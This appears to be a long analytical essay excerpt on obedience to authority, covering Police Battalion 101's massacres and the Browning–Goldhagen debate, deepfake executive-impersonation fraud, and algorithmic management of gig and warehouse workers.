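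On July 12 Trapp told his officers that the battalion would send the young Jewish men of Józefów to a labor camp and shoot the other Jews there, about 1,500 women, children and old people. A reserve lieutenant, whom Browning calls Buchmann, said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. He was assigned to escort the laborers instead.

The other men learned of the order at dawn the next day, when they arrived in the village. Trapp told them, in tears, that he disliked the order but that it came from above. He said the task might be easier if they remembered that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Two witnesses recalled him adding that the local Jews had supported the partisans. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. When one man did, his captain began to berate him, and Trapp told the captain to be quiet.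 Ten or twelve others followed and handed in their rifles.

That was between 2 and 3 percent of the battalion. The men had only moments to decide, in front of everyone they served with. More of them got out of the shooting as the day went on. Several asked a first sergeant for other work and got guard duty, though a captain refused the same request. Some lingered around the trucks and tried to look busy. Others asked to stop after shooting one or two people, or deliberately missed. But when a sergeant in another company repeated the offer just before his men joined the firing squads, nobody accepted it. Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers.

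By dusk the policemen had shot about 1,500 people. Over the next 16 months, according to Publishers Weekly's review of Browning's later book, *Ordinary Men*, the battalion shot some 38,000 Jews and sent another 45,000 to the gas chambers at Treblinka. At some of the largest massacres the battalion guarded the victims while other units fired, so the 38,000 seems to include people the policemen did not shoot themselves.

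### Testimony from suspects

Most of what historians know about the battalion comes from testimony its men gave West German investigators in the 1960s and early 1970s. Browning explains in Psychiatry Podcast's *Ordinary Men Transcript* that this case produced so much evidence because prosecutors questioned 210 men, most of them from the rank and file. In other cases, prosecutors usually had no list of a unit's ordinary members, so they tried the officers, who lied for one another. Some of the 210 described the massacres in more detail than Browning had ever seen in German court records.

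These men were potential suspects in the crimes they described, which had happened about twenty years earlier. A man who had shot people had a strong reason to deny it or to say that he had hated doing it. Admitting that he had hated Jews could only have made his position worse. The testimony therefore probably exaggerates the men's reluctance, and the estimate of 10 to 20 percent depends heavily on their accounts.

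### Browning's explanation

In *Ordinary Men*, a chapter of his 1992 book reprinted in The Montréal Review, Browning (2024) finds that none of the usual explanations for such killings is enough by itself. Few of the men had seen combat, so war had not already brutalized them. Nobody had picked them for being violent. Bureaucratic distance doesn't explain Józefów either, because each policeman walked into the forest beside the person he was about to shoot. Career ambition explains some of the participation. Buchmann and another man who did not shoot said they had civilian careers to return to, while many of the others hoped to stay in the police.

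Browning gives most weight to conformity. The battalion had to carry out the massacre whether or not a particular man took part, so anyone who stepped out was leaving a horrible job to his comrades. He risked their contempt in a foreign country where he had nobody else to turn to. Refusing could also look like a moral reproach to those who stayed, so most of the men who refused said they were "too weak" to kill rather than "too good" to do it. One policeman did not step out at Józefów for fear of being thought a coward, but later dropped out of his firing squad, apparently because he felt he could stop once he had tried.

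The policemen found killing easier with repetition. After Józefów, the battalion more often forced Jews onto trains, and auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the local shooting. Under this arrangement, the policemen felt hardly any responsibility. Some who had found the first massacre horrifying later volunteered for firing squads. In *An Interview With Prof. Christopher Browning* (Kaye, 1997), Browning said that people often adapt their beliefs to their behavior and that the number of eager killers grew over time. A policeman who sincerely approved of the killing in 1943 may therefore not have approved of it when he began.

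### Where the comparison with Milgram fails

Browning finds several of Milgram's results repeated in the battalion. More men dropped out when they were close to the victims. Some spared infants or people in hiding when no officer was watching, much as Milgram's participants gave weaker shocks when the experimenter gave orders by telephone.

Trapp's authority at Józefów was very different from that of Milgram's experimenter, who calmly insisted that participants continue. Trapp wept, excused people, and stayed away from the shooting, although he could invoke a much more powerful authority above him. Milgram's participants were also assured that the shocks would do no lasting damage, whereas the policemen knew that they were killing people. And nobody had spent years teaching Milgram's participants to despise the learner.

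Browning suspects that conformity mattered even more than the policemen admitted. Milgram had noted that people prefer to say they were obeying orders, because this shifts responsibility to someone else. Admitting to a fear of looking weak didn't give a policeman that excuse, so the admission is more believable.

Browning goes too far in saying that Milgram clearly demonstrated how authority and conformity reinforce each other. In Milgram's experiments, peers who backed the experimenter's orders barely raised obedience, while peers who refused cut it sharply. At Józefów, a dozen men refused in full view and few followed them. But Milgram's participants had seen all their peers quit, and the policemen saw hundreds stay. The policemen also had to go on living with their peers. Browning himself doubts that anyone could reproduce this in a laboratory.

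### Goldhagen's case for conviction

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and concluded that its members had killed willingly because they believed that Jews deserved to die. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) collects the three men's addresses to a symposium on his book. Goldhagen argued that the belief that Jews had to be eliminated from Germany had become common sense there long before Hitler, and that the Nazi state had only to act on it. If he is right, the policemen agreed with the order, and the massacre is hardly an example of obedience without persuasion.

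Some of Goldhagen's best evidence is about things the killers did without being ordered to. One member of the battalion said that so many men volunteered for firing squads, including at Józefów, that some had to stay behind. The men could order copies of photographs of the battalion's operations, and some did. Goldhagen also described a forced march of prisoners from the Helmbrechts camp at the end of the war, led by guards who were not from the battalion. An adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards to stop killing Jews. They disobeyed, and went on to kill 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women.

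Goldhagen also argued that peer pressure could not explain the killing, because if most of the policemen had disapproved, the opinion of their peers would have encouraged them to refuse. Browning replied that the men were thinking less about the victims than about whether they could get through a difficult task. One had told investigators that he thought he could master the situation, and that the Jews would not escape even if he refused. Peer pressure can also work when most people privately disapprove, if each thinks that the others approve. The men at Józefów had no chance to find out what their comrades thought before Trapp made his offer.

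### Browning's reply

Browning agreed that many ordinary Germans had taken part voluntarily, but denied that they had all wanted to. He pointed to fourteen young men from Luxembourg who served in the battalion and had not grown up in Germany. A German witness said that they were present at every action, although they seem to have been escorting laborers during the shooting at Józefów. Two of the Luxembourgers later published accounts of everything they had done to resist the Germans, and neither mentioned Jews. Browning inferred that they had not refused to shoot, because they would have boasted of it. This is plausible, but it depends on one witness and on what the two accounts leave out.

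Browning had better evidence from the town of Mir, in Belorussia, where Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew pretending to be a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post. Rufeisen recalled that three of the 13 Germans never joined expeditions against Jews, and nobody seemed to mind. He described the second in command as a beast, but had the impression that the policemen generally saw killing Jews as something dirty that was better not discussed. Unlike the Hamburg suspects, Rufeisen had no reason to make the policemen look better than they were.

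Browning described another unit to Kaye. During the war, an antisemitic police officer questioned its members about an unauthorized massacre at Marcinkance, so they had reason to exaggerate their hatred of Jews. Of the 17 men, Browning counted four or five as eager killers, while six or seven shot people who tried to escape, as their orders required. Three apparently did not shoot, one protested, and one killed himself rather than take part. Both units were tiny, but the evidence about them lacks the main weakness of the Hamburg testimony and shows a similar range of behavior.

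The policemen also killed people who were not Jewish. In January 1943 a group from the battalion was about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. The group went to the village of Niezdów, where all but the oldest residents had fled. The policemen shot the 12 to 15 who remained, most of them women, burned the village, and then went to the cinema. Hatred of Jews can't explain these killings, although contempt for Poles may have contributed.

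Browning and Goldhagen also disagreed about how to use the interrogations. Goldhagen ignored statements that favored the speaker unless other evidence supported them. That is a reasonable precaution with suspects, but it removes much of the evidence that anyone was reluctant. Browning cited a policeman who at first admitted remembering only a few minor deportations. Two days later he returned uninvited and said that at Józefów he had deliberately missed his fourth victim, run into the forest and vomited. He could have been lying, but a man who wanted only to protect himself would probably not have come back.

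Browning is more convincing than Goldhagen on whether the killers were all alike. But Goldhagen is right that the men's beliefs about their victims mattered, and Browning accepts that antisemitism made Jews easier to kill.

### Kühl on membership

The sociologist Stefan Kühl (2014) thinks both historians tie what the men did too closely to why each of them did it. In *Ordinary Organizations*, he criticizes Browning for listing many causes without explaining how they fit together, and Goldhagen for assuming that members of an organization must share its goals. Members don't usually need to share them. Employees do the work their job requires whether they care about the company's product or only about being paid. In the same way, a convinced Nazi, an ambitious sergeant and a reluctant conscript could all take part in a massacre because their unit expected it of them. Kühl calls this the "generalization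 of motives".

In Kühl's account, antisemitic training was useful even if the men paid little attention to it, because it helped make killing Jews look like a normal police duty. He also thinks the men enforced this duty on one another, often without pressure from their officers. Those who refused usually asked for a personal exemption, citing weakness, illness or conscience, and the killing could go on without them.

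Kühl says that members of armies, police forces and similar state bodies carried out more than 99 percent of the killings of Jews. There are no exact figures, and he infers this partly from how few people outside such bodies were investigated after the war. He also says that ordinary people began killing when they joined these organizations and were ordered to, and that nearly all stopped when they left. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because many left because Germany had lost the war, and by then the government that wanted the killings no longer existed.

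*Organisational reasons for the Holocaust*, a review of Kühl's book, describes it as largely familiar material in a new framework. That seems fair, but the framework helps explain how men with such different attitudes did the same work. It can't show how many of them would have done it for an organization whose aims they strongly opposed.

### What happened to people who refused

After the war, defendants regularly claimed that they would have been executed or sent to a concentration camp if they had refused to kill. According to Browning, no defendant or defense lawyer in 45 years of trials documented a single case in which someone was punished this way for refusing to kill unarmed civilians, although they had a strong incentive to find one.

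Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews* reports that a search by David Kitterman, of Northern Arizona University, found 135 cases in which individuals or groups refused to execute Jews, hostages, partisans or prisoners of war, and that none of them died for refusing. German army officials passed 50,000 death sentences for other offenses, some as minor as stealing mail. Kitterman's cases are not a random sample, and many refusals must have left no record. But if executions for refusing had been common, he or the defense lawyers would probably have found one.

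Refusing could still be dangerous. Klaus Hornig, a German officer, refused to carry out the execution of 780 Soviet prisoners of war in November 1941 and was eventually imprisoned in a concentration camp. He had also taught his men that they could refuse illegal orders, and his accusers charged him with inciting mutiny as well as disobedience. Browning similarly writes that members of killing units could decline to shoot, but faced courts-martial if they encouraged others to decline.

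The men's motives depended on what they thought would happen if they refused, which may have been worse than what actually happened to those who did. Officers in some units threatened men who hesitated. But fear of punishment does not explain Battalion 101 well, because Trapp had publicly protected the first man to step out and continued to excuse Buchmann from actions against Jews. Trapp's protection mattered a great deal, because when he was absent and the Security Police in Łuków gave the orders, even Buchmann, the battalion's most outspoken critic, led his men to a killing.

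In October 1941 the head of a German army battalion told the officers who led its three companies to kill every Jewish civilian in the areas they occupied. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers*, one complied immediately and another reportedly refused. The third tried to ignore the order until it arrived in writing, then told his first sergeant to conduct the shootings and retreated to his office. He probably had not come to believe that the killing was right, since he tried to keep away from it.

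### How far the men agreed with the order

There is no way to tell how many of the men shot people against their own moral judgment. Trapp allowed men to refuse, but Browning's evidence about conformity gives good reason to doubt that those who stayed agreed with what they were doing. Their distress doesn't prove that they disagreed, because a man can feel sick at a task that he thinks is necessary. Those who called themselves too weak to kill may have meant it, or they may have been protecting their comrades' feelings.

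The men sent to Józefów had already been exposed to some persuasion, having lived through nearly a decade of state propaganda against Jews. Browning examined the surviving training material for the Order Police and doubts that it turned anyone into a killer. About 200 issues of weekly circulars contained only two articles devoted entirely to Jews, and the most thorough pamphlet on race appeared in 1943, when the battalion had already done much of its killing. None of the material prepared policemen to shoot unarmed women and children. He does think many of the men had learned from the wider propaganda to see Jews as enemies to whom they owed nothing. This made the order easier to carry out, even for men who had never wanted to kill anyone.

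Józefów is therefore some evidence that an authority can get people to kill without persuading each of them that the killing is right, but poor evidence that it can do so without persuading them of anything. Trapp's own attempt at persuasion was a few sentences about bombs and partisans, and he cried and said that he disliked the order. Most of his men carried it out anyway, and he could excuse those who would not because he had plenty of others to take their places.

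## Fraudsters who pose as the boss

The policemen at Józefów knew their commander, and his orders came from his superiors. Office workers often have much less evidence of who is giving an order, perhaps only the name on an email or a voice on the telephone. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, a colleague or a supplier and instructs staff to send money or data. He relies on the authority the company has already given to the person he imitates.

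### What the FBI counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud cost victims more. Both figures rose from 2024, when the center received 21,442 complaints with losses of $2.77 billion. The average loss in 2025 was about $123,000, roughly six times the average for all the crimes in the report.

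In many of these cases, nobody posed as the victim's boss. The FBI's category also covers criminals who pose as suppliers or lawyers, and some of the victims are private individuals. One was an elderly home buyer in Missouri who followed emailed instructions from what looked like the title company and sent more than $1.3 million to a criminal's account. A title company can tell a buyer where to send the money, but it isn't the buyer's superior. The FBI doesn't say how much of the $3.05 billion went to people posing as executives.

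Victims mentioned AI in only 135 of the complaints, with losses of about $30 million, or 1 percent of the total. This is almost certainly an undercount, because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only when it mentions AI. A clerk who receives a well-written email can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and someone who recognized the boss's voice on the phone may never learn how the caller produced it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams likewise don't realize how far AI was involved. Some people who mention AI may be wrong, but that seems unlikely to offset the undercount.

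The fraud can work without deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person. Losses had already reached $2.95 billion in 2023, when convincing deepfakes were harder to make.

### A video meeting in Hong Kong

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It said the company needed to make a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud.

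According to the Hong Kong police, the employee then joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes. The employee put the doubts aside and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The fraud was discovered only when the employee contacted head office. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the company involved.

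The employee had been suspicious for good reason, and nobody seems to have argued that secret payments were wise. The meeting gave the employee what looked like proof that the message was genuine. It served as an authenticity check, a test of whether an instruction comes from the person it seems to come from, but the criminals had arranged it themselves.

They also didn't have to be good at conversation. The police said that the figures on the screen asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave their instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, with hardly any real exchange. This would have seemed very strange between friends but may have seemed normal from a busy senior executive, so the pretended rank helped to hide how limited the imitation was.

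The fake colleagues probably mattered mainly because they made the meeting believable. They also weren't going to object to the payments, which real colleagues might have done.

### False chief executives and false lawyers

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports the central allegation, that they and others tricked companies into sending them more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026.

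Prosecutors say the group often began by emailing someone in a company's accounting department. The email appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The group followed up with a telephone or video call, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false chief executive then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major international firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. A member of the group posed as the lawyer and told the employee where to send the money.

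Soall allegedly played most of the British lawyers. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", meant to convince victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

No court has tested these allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested the men in Spain and Britain between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. When the Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) appeared, lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit had not responded to a request for comment, and it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer. The published account of the scheme therefore comes entirely from the prosecution.

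Prosecutors have listed six losses, from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a financial technology company in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds these up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the $129 million the group allegedly took. That is slightly more than the FBI recorded for all business email compromise involving AI in 2025. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, and victims outside the United States may have reported their losses elsewhere or not at all. But if the group took the $129 million at a steady rate, it took about $77 million in 2025, more than twice the FBI's figure. This is another reason to think the FBI's figure is much too low.

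AI made the callers look and sound like people with authority, and at least some of their words came from a script that a man had written by hand. The Justice Department calls the group's technology "super intelligence", but nothing in the allegations requires technology that advanced.

Criminals have used similar stories with less technology. *Recidivist Defendant Sentenced To Six Years In Prison For Orchestrating Million-Dollar Fraud*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes how Jonathan Ghertler posed as senior leaders of two Manhattan investment firms. Companies that those firms owned lost more than $1 million, and Ghertler received six years in prison. A Department of Justice complaint that appears to belong to the same case describes a false general counsel who asked such companies to fund an internal investigation, supposedly into links between the firm's senior employees and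 the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. This story explained why the firm needed money and why nobody should talk about it. Ghertler also impersonated a law firm partner on calls with the federal agents investigating him.

### Attempts that failed

*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes one of the attempts in the New York case. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm received a message that seemed to come from the chief executive. It mentioned a deal and a nondisclosure agreement, and referred the employee to a lawyer at a prominent firm. The employee authorized a transfer of $2.85 million, which the investment firm's operations department stopped at the last moment.

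That employee had obeyed completely, but the fraud failed because the payment still had to pass through people the criminals had not deceived. Something similar happened in Oregon, where the FBI says a city government sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account in 2025. The receiving bank knew of an earlier fraud involving the account and asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. The sending bank then recalled the money.

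A Ferrari executive stopped an attempted fraud by questioning the caller, Bloomberg reported in July 2024. The executive had received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They concerned a large acquisition, mentioned a nondisclosure agreement and asked for discretion. The sender then telephoned, convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

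The Ferrari executive and the Arup employee both had doubts and looked for some sign that the instruction was genuine. The Arup employee relied on faces and voices, which software can copy. The Ferrari executive asked about a private conversation that the caller knew nothing about. The executive also knew Vigna well enough to talk about books, which probably helped, because a junior clerk might not have dared to quiz the chief executive or known what to ask.

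The same year, an employee of LastPass, which makes password software, received calls, texts and a voicemail with an imitation of its chief executive's voice. The employee ignored them because they came through an unusual channel and the sender pressed too hard for a quick response.

### Why the instructions were hard to question

The criminals often chose people whose job is to pay money when a superior tells them to. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the New York group contacted lower-level employees. Questioning an odd request from the chief executive is harder for a clerk than questioning one from a colleague at the next desk, because the clerk has to suggest that the chief executive might be an impostor or might be acting improperly. Many clerks have also never spoken to the chief executive, so they don't know how the real one talks or what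 the real one would ask for.

All of these stories involved secrecy, which seems legitimate in a business deal. Companies do keep acquisitions confidential, sometimes because the law requires it, so an employee can see keeping quiet as a professional duty. The employee can also take secrecy as the reason for anything odd, such as an unfamiliar phone number or a payment outside the usual routine.

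Its more important effect is probably to keep the employee away from colleagues. An employee who tells nobody won't hear the kind of objection that led many of Milgram's participants to stop. The "Lawyer Call" script, if prosecutors describe it correctly, suggests that the group understood this and didn't trust the word "confidential" to keep the employee quiet.

The false lawyer seemed to confirm the story from outside the company. Agreement between two independent people is normally decent evidence, and lawyers have a professional reputation to lose, but here the same group controlled both the false boss and the false lawyer. The man who called the restaurants used a cruder version of this tactic when he claimed to have the store manager on another line. Having the lawyer give the payment instruction may also have made it look like a legal formality.

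Urgency seems less important in the biggest cases, although people who write about these frauds usually stress it too. The Arup employee made 15 transfers, too many for a moment of panic, and published accounts of the New York indictment contain little about deadlines. At LastPass, urgency helped expose the fraud. But the criminals used all of these elements together, so no one can tell from these cases how much each one contributed.

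### Deceived about who was asking

The victims of these frauds were not acting against their consciences. Nothing suggests that the Arup employee thought it wrong to move company money at the chief financial officer's request. Victims have a reason to say afterward that they were completely fooled, since they would otherwise seem careless or complicit. But they gained nothing from the payments, and most likely they sincerely believed the requests were real.

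The search in the restaurant case would have been unlawful even if a real police officer had ordered it, so Donna Summers needed a legality check, which means asking whether anyone may order the act. A chief financial officer usually may order a payment, so a legality check at Arup might well have revealed nothing wrong.

The one exception is when an employee knows that even the real chief executive has no right to tell staff to skip the company's payment rules, but pays anyway. That employee partly resembles Hofling's nurses, who accepted a telephone order although they knew the hospital's rules forbade it.

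The Arup employee started out skeptical and ended up convinced, so the criminals did persuade the employee in a broad sense, but only about who was speaking. A stranger who asked for HK$200 million and told the employee to keep it quiet would probably have failed, however eloquent. The criminals needed only the sort of explanation that a real executive would have given, and executives don't usually explain much.

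Limiting an intelligent agent's ability to argue would therefore do little to prevent this kind of fraud if the agent could still imitate people well. But an impostor can order only what the real person could plausibly order, and a single call to that person can end the fraud.

### How often people obey an imitated superior

The group targeted thousands of companies, according to the Associated Press's report on the New York indictment. The number that paid is not public, but the itemized losses allow a rough guess. The six companies lost an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies would account for the $129 million. If the group targeted 2,000 companies, the lowest number that "thousands" allows, then about 1.2 percent of them would have paid, and the share would be smaller if there were more targets.

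This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Prosecutors may have itemized only the largest losses, in which case there were more victims. Even 100 victims would be only 5 percent of 2,000 companies.

This low rate is far below the 65 percent who went to the end in Milgram's baseline experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the employees may never have opened the email, or may have deleted it as obvious spam without considering whether to obey. Others may have tried to obey and been stopped by an operations department. The share who complied once they believed they were speaking to the chief executive could be very high, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. Like the restaurant caller, the criminals could tolerate many failures, since one success was worth millions.

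Experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers know how many people received the instruction. In 2004 Aaron Ferguson, who taught at the United States Military Academy at West Point, emailed 512 cadets under the name of a colonel who didn't exist. He wrote that there was a problem with their grade report and instructed them to click on a link. About 80 percent did. A military academy trains people to obey colonels, so this is probably near the highest rate to expect from any group. Ferguson also had no comparison group that received the same message from someone without rank, and cadets worried about their grades might have clicked no matter who sent it.

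Emma Williams, Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson (2018) came closer to isolating the effect of authority. They studied nine simulated fraudulent emails that an organization had sent to about 62,000 of its employees, and found that people were more likely to click when the email contained signs of authority. With only nine emails, other differences between the messages could explain some of the result.

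Authority made less difference in person. In an experiment that Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues published in 2015, 31 people posed as strangers with a plausible request and asked 118 university employees in their offices for their keys. Half of the visitors claimed authority. The claim had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because so many employees complied anyway. Among those who had received no warning, 62.5 percent handed over their keys. The groups, of about 60 employees each, were also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

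Clicking a link takes a second and seems harmless, and even someone who hands over an office key can easily ask for it back. These experiments therefore can't show how often an accountant would send several million dollars to someone imitating the chief executive, particularly after a convincing video call. A realistic test would need the company's consent, a believable deepfake and staff who knew about neither. No published experiment seems to have combined these conditions with a payment of that size.

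## Workers who take instructions from software

Many drivers, couriers and warehouse workers take orders every day from software that nobody would mistake for a person. Researchers call the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers "algorithmic management". Unlike the orders from criminals who used software to imitate chief executives, these orders are genuine, so a false belief about who is giving them can't explain why workers follow them.

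### How an app directs a driver

Rosenblat and Stark (2016) read Uber drivers' online forums for nine months and interviewed seven drivers for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*. Their figures date from about 2015, and drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions than most, but the basic sequence has changed little.

When a passenger requests a ride, Uber's app gives a driver about 15 seconds to accept, and no human dispatcher takes part. In 2015 the app showed neither the destination nor the fare, though Uber has since begun showing both to many drivers. Drivers could decline requests at the time, but Uber required them to accept a high share, such as 80 or 90 percent, and to cancel very few.

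Uber also set the price, and drivers could agree to charge less but not more. In Savannah, Georgia, a minimum fare of $5 left the driver with at most $3.20 before expenses. Where demand is high, the software temporarily raises fares (Uber calls this surge pricing) and shows the area on a map to attract drivers. Staff could adjust a driver's pay afterward. One driver lost about half a fare when a passenger complained about the route, then recovered it by sending Uber dash-cam footage of the passenger giving directions.

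After the ride, the passenger rates the driver from one to five stars. Drivers needed an average of about 4.6 to keep their accounts, though this varied somewhat between cities. Humans make the judgment at this step, but many passengers didn't know that four stars was in effect a failing grade. Drivers said they could not get unfair ratings removed.

The last step is deactivation, in which Uber suspends the account or closes it permanently. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over how it deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the regulator found that the system could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Uber said in a Reuters story carried by Euronext that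 suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It is appealing the fine.

### How software directs a warehouse picker

A picker collects the items that customers have ordered. Most of the public evidence about how software manages pickers concerns Amazon.

A scanner or screen shows a warehouse picker which item to take next and where to find it. The software compares the number of items the picker handles per hour with a target, which Amazon has based on the speed of other people doing the same job. It also adds up the gaps between scans as "time off task". A supervisor can help with a jammed machine or a missing item, but doesn't normally choose the tasks or set the target.

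Internal documents from Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, which Motherboard reported on in 2022, listed the penalties for too much idle time. Thirty unexplained minutes in a day could bring a written warning, and two hours could bring dismissal. Managers were supposed to ask for an explanation first, so a person could intervene. Amazon had said in 2021 that it would average idle time over a longer period.

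How much managers used this discretion is less clear. In a letter The Verge published in 2019, Amazon's lawyers wrote that the system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override it. The lawyers were answering a claim that the company had singled out a worker in Baltimore, so they had reason to play down managers' discretion. They also wrote that the Baltimore warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in just over a year. It employed about 2,500 people full time.

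### How common it is

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey, first published in 2025, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Ninety percent of American managers said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure was 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan.

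The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counted any of 15 uses in these figures, including software that only draws up a work schedule or records hours. The figures therefore don't mean that software manages most workers the way it manages an Uber driver. Across all six countries, 14 percent of firms used software to sanction poor performance. American firms were an exception, with about 90 percent using some kind of evaluation tool.

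Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reports a much lower figure, with a quarter of workplaces using algorithms or AI to make decisions that affect employees. The figures probably differ mostly because the surveys counted different things. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, where software controls every step from offer to deactivation.

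### Pace and injuries

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American labor unions, calculated injury rates from the reports that companies file with federal safety regulators. In 2022, Amazon's warehouses had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 3.2 at other American warehouses. An injury counted as serious if the worker had to take time off or move to lighter duties. In 2023, researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, and 41 percent said they had been injured on the job there.

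Neither figure shows that the software caused the injuries. Amazon's warehouses differ from others in what they ship, how they use robots and perhaps how carefully they record injuries. Workers who have been hurt may also be more willing to answer a survey about their job.

Better evidence comes from Amazon's decision early in the pandemic to stop disciplining warehouse workers for being slow. According to a December 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labor committee, an internal Amazon team studied the effects, concluded that the pause had reduced injuries, and recommended keeping it. Amazon did not keep it, and says that a second team reviewed the work and found the conclusion invalid. That criticism may have some merit, since the pandemic changed much else in the warehouses, but the comparison at least involves the same company with and without the threat of punishment.

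If the first team was right, the rate on the screen pushed people to work at a harmful speed mainly because of what happened to those who fell behind. It is hard to say how many workers complied in the sense that Milgram's participants did. The dismissal of roughly one in eight workers in Baltimore is weak evidence that most met their targets, because people who couldn't or wouldn't keep up often left before being dismissed. Some of those dismissed were also presumably trying as hard as they could.

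### Why workers comply

Pay and the fear of losing it explain much of why workers obey software. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch report that drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because declining could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Their fear was reasonable, since nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. About one in seven of those surveyed had therefore lost access to work over something they hadn't done.

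Workers with very little money to fall back on may accept a bad offer whatever they think of the company making it. In a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, and more than half had gone a full day without a proper meal during the past year because they could not afford one.

Belief in the company's right to give orders seems to matter less, at least among the drivers Rosenblat and Stark studied. Uber called them "partners" and entrepreneurs, but none of those interviewed thought the work made them entrepreneurs. When Uber cut fares and sent graphs showing that drivers would earn more as a result, drivers on the forums called it "Uber math" and propaganda. One interviewee asked how the company could penalize drivers for refusing trips if accepting them was supposed to be their choice. Many of these drivers still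 went on accepting rides on Uber's terms.

Others viewed the arrangement more favorably. A driver in Seattle liked that Uber logged every route because it stopped drivers from cheating passengers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a research review, cites studies in which some drivers felt that the app gave them real autonomy and saw the company as an ally. Workers can therefore follow much the same instructions while disagreeing sharply about whether the company treats them fairly.

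Some compliance is closer to habit. A driver has 15 seconds to answer each offer, which leaves little time to consider it. Uber drivers also described checking for surge prices as soon as they woke up, and Rosenblat and Stark compare the appeal to gambling. Kellogg and colleagues argue that employers can "manufacture consent" by making work feel like a game, with points, badges and occasional large rewards, so that workers focus on winning and think less about whether the terms are good.

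Uber also tried persuasion. A driver who was about to log off might see the question "Are you sure you want to go offline?" and a claim that demand was very high nearby. Some drivers kept working despite considerable fatigue, while others had learned to distrust such messages. Uber described its predictions of demand in much the same language as its measurements of current demand, so drivers could easily mistake a prediction for a measurement. One driver complained of waiting half an hour in a surge area without a request.

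Workers who objected often had nobody to argue with. Uber's support staff answered drivers by email, frequently with standard replies, and some drivers wrote "escalate to manager", hoping to reach someone with more power. Kellogg and colleagues found that replacing a manager with an algorithm makes it harder for workers to question an instruction.

Milgram's participants more often refused or quietly cheated once the experimenter had left the room. Ride-hailing drivers don't have to face anyone either, and ignoring an app isn't embarrassing. But the software records every refusal and may penalize it automatically, so quiet cheating is much harder. Drivers accept rides they would rather refuse, and the awkwardness of defying someone in person can't explain this, though it may explain much of what happened in Milgram's laboratory.

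Some of this compliance is therefore not obedience in the strict sense. A driver who takes a ride for the money is making a trade, which French and Raven would class as a response to reward power. One who takes it to avoid deactivation is responding to a threat, or coercive power. Neither is responding to legitimate power. In most jobs all three kinds of power are present, because the employer's position includes control over pay. Researchers can't easily separate them in workplace studies, but they can try to in laboratory experiments where a machine gives the orders.

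### The firm behind the software

The app's power to reward and punish comes from the firm. Uber decides what rating is too low and who may use its platform, and Amazon decides what happens to a worker with two hours of idle time. If either company stopped attaching consequences to the numbers, as Amazon temporarily did with slow work, workers would still see the instructions but have much less reason to follow them.

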